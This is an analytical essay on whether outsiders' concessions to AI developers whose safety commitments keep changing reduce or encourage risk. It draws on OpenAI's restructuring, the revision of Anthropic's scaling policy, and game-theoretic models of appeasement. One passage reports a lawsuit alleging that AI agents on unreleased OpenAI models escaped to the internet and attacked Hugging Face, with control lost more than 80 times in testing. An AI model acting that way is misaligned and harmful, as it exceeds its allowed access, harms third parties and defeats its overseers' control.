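# Concessions to AI developers whose stated goals keep shifting: do they reduce or encourage risk?

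## What counts as a concession to an AI developer?

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to a restructuring of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In return, OpenAI promised that its nonprofit parent would control the new for-profit corporation and that directors would decide safety questions without considering stockholders' profits.

A concession is something of value that an outsider gives up to a developer, whether or not the outsider gets anything in return. A developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, and an outsider is anyone who bargains with such a company over its conduct, such as a regulator, legislator, attorney general, funder or advocate. Conditions are obligations that a developer takes on in return for a concession. The two attorneys general gave up their chance to contest OpenAI's restructuring, and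 OpenAI accepted conditions in return. Officials sometimes use "concession" to mean something the developer gives up. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's Office announced that it had "secured concessions" from the company.

It would be easier to judge whether such concessions make a developer more or less likely to do something dangerous if outsiders knew what developers want. Outsiders can read a developer's stated goals in its charter, its filings and its safety framework (a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them). But developers have rewritten such documents, sometimes more than once. Outsiders also can't observe a developer's aims, meaning what it would choose when its goals conflict, such as when a safety test could delay a launch.

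### Four kinds of concession

A unilateral gift is a concession made without requiring anything in return. In November 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to restore and widen tax incentives for clean electricity, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δεσμεύεται για διαφάνεια στα νέα data centers της* (2026), a Greek news report on the company's data centers. If Congress did so and required nothing of the companies that benefit, it would be making a unilateral gift, though not to OpenAI alone.

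The attorneys general made a concession in exchange for conditions. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the commitments the department obtained as a condition of its "Statement of No Objection".

Forbearance means not enforcing a rule, or delaying its enforcement. In 2025 members of Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing any law on AI for ten years. This would have been forbearance on a very large scale, though an unusual case because Congress would have imposed it on the states. The California Attorney General's Office wrote to congressional leaders several times to oppose the ban, and Congress dropped it in July.

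Cooperation covers money, staff and endorsement. Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on AI safety, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware endorsed Delaware's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, saying he was "thrilled" with it (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

The kinds overlap in practice. Christiano lent OpenAI his expertise and his name, which is a concession by a safety advocate. His appointment also fulfilled one of California's conditions, that the nonprofit have another director who does not sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical web page published a year after the deal, describes the appointment as the bare minimum that the agreement required and suggests that the motive may have been public relations. One event can therefore be a concession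 to the developer from one outsider and something the developer owed to another, so its classification depends on which outsider one considers.

The opposite of a concession is resistance, which means refusing a developer's demand and accepting the consequences of the dispute. Resistance can also draw promises. InfoCom reports that two days after a round of local votes on data centers, OpenAI pledged to publish building plans and avoid broad confidentiality agreements with public officials. In 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, voters had backed restrictions or rejected proposals that favored construction. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the votes caused the pledge.

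### Two meanings of appeasement

Appeasement is the usual word for giving way to someone threatening, and it is now nearly always an insult. The historian Kennedy, in *A Time to Appease*, traces it to a French word for satisfying hunger or thirst and cooling tensions. It kept a favorable sense until the 1930s, when British governments tried to satisfy Hitler and failed. DiMuccio (1998), in *Review Essay*, complained that most journalists and politicians, and many scholars, still relied on the view formed after that failure and ignored later research.

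Researchers define appeasement differently. Kennedy, in *Reading History*, says it originally meant satisfying grievances through rational negotiation and compromise. Rock's definition in *Appeasement in International Politics* is similarly broad, covering strategies that range from pure inducements through reciprocity to inducements mixed with threats. The political scientist Treisman, in *Rational Appeasement* (2004), objects that definitions this broad make it easy to see why appeasement would sometimes be good. Rock's does not even require the appeaser to concede anything. Treisman uses the word for unilateral concessions to an actual or potential challenger, made in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict. He then defends the harder claim that such concessions are sometimes rational, even toward an aggressor nobody expects to reform, because fighting one challenger can use up the resources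 needed to deter the next.

Whether appeasement is judged a good policy depends partly on how the word is defined. The OpenAI settlement is appeasement in Kennedy's sense, because the parties had a quarrel and negotiated a compromise, but not in Treisman's, because the attorneys general asked for conditions and got them. If the settlement turns out well, that is evidence for appeasement in the broad sense but not for unilateral concessions. The narrow sense, which implies no blame, is more useful for AI policy because it separates two options an outsider has to choose between, conceding something for nothing and conceding it in exchange for something else.

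### The vocabulary of bargaining

Most of the theory comes from the study of war. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of lecture slides on the bargaining model of war, starts with two states that must divide a territory worth 1. One proposes a split, and the other accepts it or fights. Fighting harms both, so there is always a range of splits that both prefer to a fight. The slides give three reasons why states might fight anyway: the disputed thing can't be divided, one side doesn't know how much a fight would harm the other, or power is shifting.

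The same set-up works for a regulator and a developer, the two *players*, who disagree about how strict a safety rule should be. Their *payoffs*, the value each places on an outcome, come from dividing a total of 1, and the strictest rule gives all of it to the regulator. Using invented numbers, suppose that if they go to court, the regulator expects to end up with 0.6 and the developer with 0.4, before costs. Going to court costs the regulator 0.1, so it is worth 0.5 to the regulator.

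The regulator doesn't know how much the developer would lose by fighting. A patient developer would lose 0.1, so it will settle for 0.3 or more. A hurried developer, which needs the matter closed before a product launch, would lose 0.3 and will settle for as little as 0.1. Game theory calls these hidden characteristics *types*. The regulator's *belief* is the probability q it assigns to facing the patient type. Its two sensible offers are 0.3, which either type would accept, and 0.1, which only the hurried type would accept.

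| Share offered to the developer | Patient type | Hurried type | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | accepts | accepts | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | fights | accepts | 0.9 − 0.4q |

The last entry averages the values for the two types, 0.9 if the developer is hurried and 0.5 if it is patient and fights. The larger concession is better for the regulator whenever q is above one half. If q is 0.7, the smaller offer yields only 0.62 on average.

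An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies and beliefs in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone, and in which beliefs fit the behavior that players observe. When q is 0.7, the regulator offers 0.3 and both types of developer accept. The regulator avoids a fight and ends up with more than a fight would have given it, but because both types accept, it doesn't learn which type it is dealing with. When q is 0.3, the regulator offers 0.1 and learns the developer's type from the response, but there is a fight if the developer is patient.

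The regulator can't learn a developer's type just by asking. A hurried developer that passes for a patient one gets 0.3 instead of 0.1, so both types would claim to be patient. Claims that the speaker loses nothing by making are called *cheap talk*. A *costly signal* is an act that burdens one type more than another and so reveals something about the actor. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the examples of moving an army into position, which uses up resources, and a leader's public promise not to back down, which loses the leader votes if broken. Types can also differ in traits other than patience. For AI developers, the more important trait is probably whether their aims are limited, so that some concession would satisfy them, or unlimited.

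*Discounting* means valuing later payoffs less than present ones. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a payoff of 0.7 next year is worth 0.63 today. A regulator who discounts heavily, perhaps because an election is near, will accept a quiet settlement now and care less about its later consequences.

*Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself. Suppose the developer grows so quickly that a year from now the regulator could expect only 0.3 from a court fight. A patient developer would then refuse anything below 0.6 unless someone could make it keep an earlier promise to accept less. A regulator who foresees this may go to court now. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself.

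### Risk is not the same as conflict

Risk here means the chance that a developer trains or deploys dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. The definition includes training because a model can be dangerous before it is released. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an episode that July in which AI agents running on experimental, unreleased OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, for about two and a half days. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the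 allegations by saying that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The theory of war instead measures the chance that two parties fight. A peaceful settlement is a success almost by definition, since it spares both sides the losses from fighting. With AI, avoiding conflict can leave the risk high. An outsider who grants every demand will have no conflict with the developer but may still face a great deal of risk. A lawsuit is open conflict, but it may lower the risk if a judge orders better safeguards. In the example above, the regulator does better with 0.7 than with 0.5, but neither number includes the harm to people outside the negotiation if the weaker rule allows an accident. A result such as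 "concessions prevent war" therefore does not carry over to AI until someone has shown what the developer does after conflict is avoided.

### Where the comparison with states breaks down

Hidden information and unreliable promises also occur outside relations between states. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists both among seven factors that can make dealings between AI systems go wrong. Other parts of the theory apply less well to companies.

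The biggest difference between an AI developer and a rising state is that courts can enforce the developer's contracts. A rising state's promises are weak because no court has authority over it. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. This reduces the commitment problem but doesn't remove it, because a court can enforce only what the parties wrote down, and only on facts that someone can prove. In its 2026 complaint, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. A voluntary pledge with no contract behind it is even harder for a court to enforce.

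Firms also answer to investors. Microsoft received a 27% stake in the restructured company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). In June 2026 OpenAI said it had confidentially filed for a public share offering, a week after its rival Anthropic announced the same step, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. Treating such a company as one player with one set of aims is a simplification. Its aims may change when its owners do, and its current managers' promises may not outlast that change. California's condition that directors set aside stockholders' interests on safety questions is meant to address this problem. *OpenAI Report Card* expresses doubt that the condition can work while nearly the same people sit on the nonprofit's board and the company's.

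In the model of war, whatever territory one state gains, the other loses, but an outsider can benefit from what it concedes to a developer. California's memorandum opens by noting that OpenAI generates thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit for the state, and that it will bring in tax revenue. Senator Coons praised the Delaware agreement partly because it strengthened his state's position in corporate governance. An outsider may thus give up much less than it appears to, because some of the value comes back. This is also a reason for caution about the outsider's judgment, since an official whose state profits from a developer's growth has a motive to find the developer's promises convincing.

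Finally, a developer's agreement with one outsider does not bind the others. The day after the two attorneys general announced their agreements, Elon Musk's lead lawyer said the agreements could not "sanitize" OpenAI's conduct and vowed to keep fighting the company in court.

### Four ways a concession can act

Three of the four mechanisms below come from Treisman's survey of earlier models, and the other comes from the slides on shifting power. A single concession can trigger several of them, and some may reduce risk while others increase it.

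- It can reveal aims, because a developer with limited aims stops asking once it has what it wanted and one with unlimited aims comes back, which is the trade-off in Robert Powell's model of a declining state that buys information with lost advantage.
- It can shift power, because the money, time or legal freedom that a developer gains today strengthens its hand in the next dispute.
- It can build a reputation, because other developers may infer that an outsider who yielded once will yield to them as well, an argument that David Kreps and Robert Wilson put into mathematical form.
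- It can change incentives, because a developer that already has much of what it wants may find a further fight less worth having, as Jack Hirshleifer argued of states whose appetite for aggression shrinks when a rival buys them off.

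## What can outsiders infer when a developer's stated goals change?

A developer may rewrite a promise because it learned that the promise was a poor one, because its rivals pushed it to, or because it never meant to keep the promise. Outsiders have to infer the developer's aims from the old text, the new text and sometimes an explanation.

### OpenAI's mission in its tax returns

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI must describe its mission every year in a public tax return called Form 990. Willison explains in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026) that the wording has some legal weight because the Internal Revenue Service can use it to judge whether the organization still deserves its tax exemption. Willison compared each statement from 2016 to 2024 with the one before.

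In its 2016 mission statement, OpenAI said it wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", help the world build "safe AI technology", and "openly share" its plans and capabilities. The table shows which mission statements contain these phrases and which contain the word "safely", as in AI "that safely benefits humanity".

| Return for | "openly share" | "safe AI technology" | "safely" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
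|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2018–2021 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2022–2023 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2024 | no | no | no | no |

The word "safely" first appears in OpenAI's mission statement in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, and OpenAI kept it for one more year. The word is not in the 2016 statement on Siviq, the 2018 statement on Siviq's page *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, OpenAI's *Form 990* (2021), which covers 2020, or the 2021 text on Intellispect. Gioino (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that "safely" was in every return before 2024, but her own list of the wordings agrees with the returns. Her list also has six wordings and therefore five changes, one fewer than her headline gives. Every return before 2024 did mention safe AI technology, so the 2024 mission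 statement is the first with no reference to safety.

The returns also reach the public late. OpenAI signed its 2018 return, the first without "openly share", in November 2019, the same year it created a for-profit subsidiary. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 on 17 November 2025, a few weeks after two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the company's new structure. People negotiating over that structure in October therefore could not have learned of the new wording from the return.

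OpenAI's full 2024 mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI uses artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Ebrahim noticed the deletion while reviewing the return, according to *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, and he takes it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products.

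Outsiders can infer little about OpenAI's aims from its deletion of the financial clause. In late 2024, investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business. After that, a claim to need no financial return would have been hard to defend, and almost any developer in OpenAI's position would have dropped it. Investors had no obvious reason to want "safely" removed, so outsiders could learn more from that deletion.

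Several facts weaken Ebrahim's reading, though. The short wording predates the return, since a former director used nearly the same words to explain why OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. A California copy of OpenAI's 2020 return already gives the mission in a similar form, though it includes the word "safe". OpenAI maintains that it rephrased its mission to serve the same goal, and it still writes of AI that "safely benefits humanity" when describing the year's work in its 2024 return.

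A less noticed edit supports Ebrahim. In its 2022 tax return, OpenAI described its related companies as legally bound to pursue the mission, which included following "uncompromised principles of safety" and working "unencumbered by profit incentives". The 2024 return kept the legal obligation but dropped both phrases. Someone at OpenAI probably made this edit deliberately, but a change to a tax form is weak evidence on its own that the company became less careful.

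### Pledges to pause

Safety frameworks contain more specific promises than mission statements, so changes to them should be easier to interpret. Anthropic pledged in earlier versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, according to its page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

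In *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, Zhu notes that Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made unilaterally. Judging by the exception for competitors, its main argument seems to be that if one developer pauses and the others carry on, someone still builds the dangerous systems, and the developer that was willing to pause has less influence over how. But the new rule is harder to check. To know whether Anthropic should have paused under the old pledge, an outsider needed to know about its models and safeguards. Under the new rule, the outsider must also know how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic is.

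The pause pledge was one of many changes. Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 of the policy into version 3.0. Of these, 56 were weakened, removed or moved to other documents, and four were strengthened. Anthropic also added 26 commitments.

Zhu also traced 42 commitments in the framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, between February and August 2025. xAI weakened, removed or moved 17 of them, strengthened ten and added seven. It published no account of what it had changed, for this or any other revision. Unlike xAI, Anthropic gave reasons for its revision, though that revision weakened a much larger share of the old text.

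How much it matters that a developer weakens a promise depends on how strong the promise was to begin with. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so criteria that nobody could meet can't fully explain the low scores.

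Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had made their commitments weaker or less precise without clear justification. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A developer that has never stated a limit can accept more risk without revising its framework, so a stable framework is not reliable evidence of stable aims. A developer that made precise promises also exposes itself to more criticism when it retreats from them than one that promised little. Stelling and colleagues scored documents rather than conduct, and they did so before Anthropic published version 3.0.

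### Changes that developers do not announce

Readers can find out what changed in a framework by comparing the two versions line by line, but most people will rely on the developer's own summary. Zhu measured how much people would miss by relying on these summaries. He collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, together with every changelog, announcement or marked-up comparison they had published. Seven of the twelve had revised their frameworks at least once under a new label.

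Zhu studied individual commitments, meaning any statements in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however loosely. He counted a change to a commitment as material if it altered the commitment's scope, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. He called the change announced if someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. He called it partially announced if the account mentioned the commitment or its general class without giving the direction or substance of the change, and silent otherwise.

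This gives two rates. With M material changes, of which S are silent and P partially announced,

strict rate = (S + P) / M, and lenient rate = S / M.

In the move to version 3.0, for instance, Anthropic did not announce 27 of the 86 changes and only partially announced another 31. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is therefore 67%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the first, is 31%. One of the unannounced changes removed a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published a full marked-up comparison for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

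Across the eight revisions that came with some account of the changes, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were silent on the strict measure and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. Counting xAI's revisions as well, developers weakened, removed or moved commitments in 75% of the changes to existing commitments. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions.

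Google DeepMind's framework had set a threshold for AI that speeds up research, giving the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace. In the revision, DeepMind replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", which has no number, and said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to continue enabling outside research and government access. In the next version, it kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation and did not mention the change in its twelve-item changelog.

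Zhu's figures have some weaknesses. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, although Anthropic's framework was among the documents. The results are hardly flattering to Anthropic, but an outside check would help. Two further models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed less on which ones developers had announced, scoring 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all of that disagreement was over whether changes were announced or partially announced, so the lenient rate is safer to rely on than the strict one. The strict rate also falls to 49% if one counts whole sections instead of single commitments. Nobody has made the same measurement for another industry, so it isn't clear whether these rates are unusually high.

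Leaving a change out of a changelog also doesn't prove that a developer is hiding it. Zhu considers an idea from Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the Challenger disaster, that specialists in a large organization see only their own part, so nobody sees everything that has changed. This would explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not why they omit weakenings more often than strengthenings. That imbalance fits better with research on organizations that show outsiders one set of rules while doing something else. Zhu still declines to infer a motive, because changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the measures they have added.

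### Why a developer might weaken a promise

The most charitable explanation is that developers learned from experience. They wrote these documents before anyone had much experience with the systems described, and some promises were bound to be badly designed. OpenAI gives this explanation for its move into commercial products. It had written in its application for tax exemption that it did not plan to play any role in developing them, according to The Himalayan Times. A spokesperson later said the organization had come to believe that products that help people solve problems are the best way to accomplish its mission.

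A developer may instead have changed its goals under pressure from rivals, while still thinking the old promise was right. It would keep the promise if its competitors made the same one, but expects to lose staff, customers and investment by keeping it alone. The new exception in Anthropic's policy has this form. Stelling and colleagues found that several other developers also measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could then fall collectively. Each developer could truthfully say it was no worse than the others while all of them became less careful.

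The last explanation is that the developer never intended to make the sacrifices its promise required. It made the promise to attract donors and idealistic researchers or to discourage regulation, and dropped it once it had what it wanted.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales describe a process that fits none of these neatly, which they call *amoral drift*. Companies tend to shed their social commitments over time, even when the people who made those commitments were sincere. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains the mechanism. A bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by making it "dirty", for example by polluting. A shareholder who dislikes pollution compares the extra money with the harm, but counts the harm only to the extent that their own decision affects the outcome. In an invented example, the shareholder would give up $1,000 to prevent the pollution if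 the choice were theirs alone, and the bidder offers them $10 more than their shares are worth. If their decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the matter, they count the harm as only 10 cents, so they sell. Other shareholders reason the same way, and the bid succeeds even if most of them would have preferred a clean company. Directors who foresee this make the company dirty themselves to keep control. Many directors also believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value.

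The theory concerns public companies with many small shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic were private and had deliberately limited their shareholders' power, OpenAI by putting a nonprofit board in charge and Anthropic by creating a trust that would elect most of its directors. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that drift will happen anyway, because employees and large technology suppliers, which it calls "superstakeholders", also hold stakes in future profits. Its main evidence is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Altman. Many employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board took him back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

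That episode counts against the idea that OpenAI's mission was never sincere, because the directors risked the company to do what they said the mission required. The episode fits drift better, since people with money at stake overruled the people who acted on the mission. The practical result may be much the same for an outsider, but if drift is the right explanation, evidence about a developer's aims goes out of date. Suppose an outsider is 80% confident that a developer would restrain itself, and that such restraint has a 10% chance of disappearing in any year. After three years without news, the outsider should be only 58% confident (0.8 × 0.9³), even if the developer's stated goals have not changed.

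Comparing how many commitments a developer strengthens and weakens could help distinguish the explanations. If developers were only learning, we would expect them to find some promises too weak and others too strong. DeepMind's most recent revision fits this pattern, since it strengthened ten commitments and weakened, removed or moved six. Anthropic's version 3.0 does not, since it strengthened four and weakened, removed or moved 56. The test is imperfect because people who write rules in advance may tend to promise too much, and Zhu points out that no theory predicts equal numbers.

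The timing of a change also helps outsiders infer the reason for it. A developer that has learned something can revise its promise at any time, while one that is avoiding a burden will tend to revise just before the promise would constrain it. Timing can't distinguish pressure from insincerity, though, because a sincere developer under pressure also gives way when its promise becomes hard to keep.

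Outsiders can test whether a developer dropped a promise because of competition or never meant it by offering to remove the competitive pressure. If the developer dropped the promise only because its rivals had made no such promise, it should support a law that binds them all, including in private lobbying over the details. If it was never sincere, it should resist the law or try to strip out its requirements. Anthropic would face another test if it had a clear lead but lacked adequate safeguards. Its new policy no longer promises a pause when it lacks such a lead, so pausing when it has one would suggest that competition was the reason for the change. But an insincere developer could choose the same exception, expecting never to admit that it was far enough ahead.

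### How far one weakening should move a belief

An outsider can work out how much a weakened pledge should matter without knowing which explanation for it is right. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an outsider thinks a developer is 50% likely to be restrained, meaning that it would hold itself back even if doing so seriously hurt its interests. Suppose also that restrained developers weaken a pledge 60% of the time, since they too learn things and face competition, and that other developers weaken it 90% of the time.

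Imagine 100 developers of each type. Sixty restrained developers and 90 others weaken the pledge, so a developer that weakens it has a 60 in 150 chance of being restrained. One weakening lowers the outsider's belief from 50% to 40%. In general, by Bayes' rule, the belief after an event is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b),

where p is the belief beforehand, a is how often restrained developers do such a thing, and b is how often others do.

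Now suppose the developer weakens a stated goal without explaining why. If restrained developers do this 20% of the time and others 60%, the estimated probability that this developer is restrained falls to 20 in 80, or 25%. The table shows the other cases these numbers imply.

| What the developer does | Restrained (of 100) | Other (of 100) | Belief that it is restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the pledge | 40 | 10 | 80% |
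| Weakens it and explains | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| Weakens it without explaining | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Weakens it, manner unknown | 60 | 90 | 40% |

An outsider can thus learn more from how a developer changes its stated goals than from the change itself. With these numbers, the outsider's belief that a developer is restrained rises slightly, from 50% to 57%, when the developer weakens a goal and explains why, because restrained developers explain themselves more often than others do. An outsider who treats all weakenings alike would instead think worse of that developer.

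By this reasoning, xAI's unexplained revision of August 2025 should worry outsiders more per weakened commitment than the change to Anthropic's pause pledge, for which Anthropic gave reasons. But Anthropic's revision belongs in both rows, because it also contained 27 changes that Anthropic didn't identify in its account of the revision. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments in total, but an outsider shouldn't apply the rule 56 times. The rule can be repeated only for independent events, and most of those changes probably came from one decision to rewrite the policy.

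The percentages are harder to estimate, because nobody has a list of developers known to be restrained and so nobody can count how often they weaken their pledges. An unexplained weakening is strong evidence against restraint only if restrained developers rarely make one, and Zhu's results suggest that omissions are common throughout the industry. If half of all restrained developers made unexplained weakenings, instead of a fifth, the belief that a developer is restrained would fall only to 45%.

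### When promises and explanations are cheap

The 57% in the table also depends on developers not reacting to it. An explanation takes little time to write, so once developers realize that outsiders think better of those who explain, the others will start explaining too. If every developer explained every weakening, outsiders would learn nothing from the explanations, and an explained weakening would again lower their belief to 40%.

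The same problem affects the original promise. A developer gives up nothing on the day it pledges to pause. The pledge becomes a credible signal of restraint only if breaking or weakening it later would hurt the developer, and if restrained developers expect to suffer that harm less often than others. Suppose the pledge is worth 15 to a developer, because regulators then leave the developer alone, and the developer loses 20 in trust if outsiders notice it weakening the pledge later. Restrained developers again weaken the pledge 60% of the time and others 90%.

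If outsiders notice every weakening, the pledge carries an expected loss of 12 for a restrained developer (60% of 20) and 18 for the other type. Only the restrained developer finds the pledge worth making, so outsiders can infer a developer's type from whether it makes one. If outsiders notice only 30% of weakenings, the share that developers' own accounts fully identified in Zhu's study, the expected losses fall to 3.6 and 5.4. Both types then make the pledge, so outsiders can't use it to tell them apart. With these numbers, outsiders would have to notice more than 83% of weakenings (15 divided by 18) for the pledge to distinguish the two types.

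Outsiders probably notice more than 30% of changes in practice. They can compare the texts themselves, and the nonprofit The Midas Project logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Even so, a developer that can quietly weaken its promises has less reason to think hard before making them, and outsiders have less reason to be impressed by them.

Legal penalties could discourage developers from breaking their promises. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The sum is also small for a company like OpenAI, which investors valued at more than $500 billion in early 2026. A developer that expects to violate its framework can also revise it first. California requires developers to publish the revised version with a justification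 within thirty days, but the justification can be as general as they like. Zhu found a strict silence rate of 60% in the three revisions that developers completed before this duty took effect in January 2026, and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the duty had no effect, but they provide no evidence that it helped.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens their stated goals, instead of giving a general statement of reasons. Anyone could check the list against the old and new versions, so a developer that left out changes that weakened its goals would risk being caught. A general statement carries much less of that risk, so restrained and unrestrained developers can both write one.

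## Should one give ground to a developer whose aims are unknown?

Outsiders have to respond to a developer's demands even when they can't work out its aims from its documents. Political scientists have studied the same problem between states, where a government must decide how to treat a rival that is growing stronger and may or may not be satisfied if it gets what it asks for.

### Two opposite mistakes

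In his 1976 book on perception in international politics, the political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways of misjudging a rival. In one, the *spiral*, one side punishes the other to improve its behavior, but the other side becomes angry or frightened and adopts wider aims or becomes readier to use force. The first side then decides that its punishment was too mild and increases it. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout on Jervis's models adds that two sides with only minor differences can end up at war this way, and that the remedy is conciliation.

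In a *deterrence failure*, one side gives way in the hope of better behavior, and the other takes this as weakness and asks for more. The classic case, according to the political science website Good Authority, is Neville Chamberlain's deal with Hitler at Munich in 1938. Chamberlain thought that giving Hitler part of Czechoslovakia would satisfy him, but the negotiations convinced Hitler that Britain would not fight for its allies.

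Jervis thought the right diagnosis depends on what the other side wants. The same policy can therefore be right for one developer and wrong for another. Suppose a regulator threatens to block a developer's next training run. A developer that would have accepted outside testing may decide that the regulator wants to shut it down, and start paying for a campaign against all regulation. But if the regulator backs off, a developer that wants no oversight at all will learn that it can ignore such threats.

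Even afterwards, outsiders can't easily tell which mistake they made. If a developer becomes more hostile after a lawsuit, supporters of conciliation will say the lawsuit provoked it, and supporters of resistance will say the developer was always hostile and the lawsuit came too late.

### Powell's declining state

Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, built a formal model of this choice, using Britain in the 1930s as his example. A state that is losing power to a rival doesn't know whether the rival's aims are limited or unlimited. It would rather satisfy limited aims than go to war, but if the aims are unlimited, it would rather fight now than later because it is getting weaker.

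The declining state therefore faces a trade-off over when to stand firm. If it does so early, it will be stronger in any war that follows, but more likely to fight one that a concession would have prevented. If it waits, it may learn more about the rising state, but it grows weaker in the meantime. Powell found that in equilibrium the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

Whether an outsider should concede to a developer's demand depends on how likely the developer's aims are to be limited, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that resisting now does 4 units of harm whatever the aims are, while conceding outright does 1 unit if they are limited and 10 if they are unlimited. These figures should include harm to the public from unsafe AI as well as the outsider's legal bills. If p is the probability that the aims are limited, conceding outright does 10 − 9p units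 of harm on average, which is less than 4 only when p is above 2/3.

The outsider could instead concede one step and resist if the developer makes a second demand. If the developer's aims are limited, the outsider loses 1, because no second demand comes. If they are unlimited, the outsider loses 7, having given something away and now facing a stronger opponent. The average loss is 7 − 6p, so testing the developer this way is better than resisting now whenever p is above 1/2.

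| Policy | Average cost if p = 40% | p = 60% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist now | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Concede outright | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Concede one step, then resist | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

An outsider who is 60% confident that the developer's aims are limited should give it part of what it wants and see what it does next. The value of this test depends on the loss from resisting late. If delay raises that loss from 7 to 10, the test is as bad as conceding outright, and the confidence needed to justify it goes back up to 2/3. If the loss is only 5, the test is worth running whenever the probability that the developer's aims are limited is above 1/4.

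Limited aims vary in size, so the outsider may make more than one concession. In a second illustration, 50 of 100 developers would stop after one concession, 30 after two, and 20 never. The outsider loses a total of 1 if the developer stops after one concession and 2 if it stops after two. If the outsider stands firm, it loses 4 at the first demand, 6 at the second and 9 at the third, including what it has already given up. If it never stands firm against a developer with unlimited aims, it loses 12.

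The outsider loses 4 by resisting at once and 3.5 on average by resisting the second demand. The best policy is to concede twice and resist the third demand, which reduces the average loss to 2.9. When a developer makes a second demand, there is still a 60% chance that one more concession will satisfy it (30 of the remaining 50). When it makes a third, there is no chance that another concession will satisfy it, so the outsider should stop conceding.

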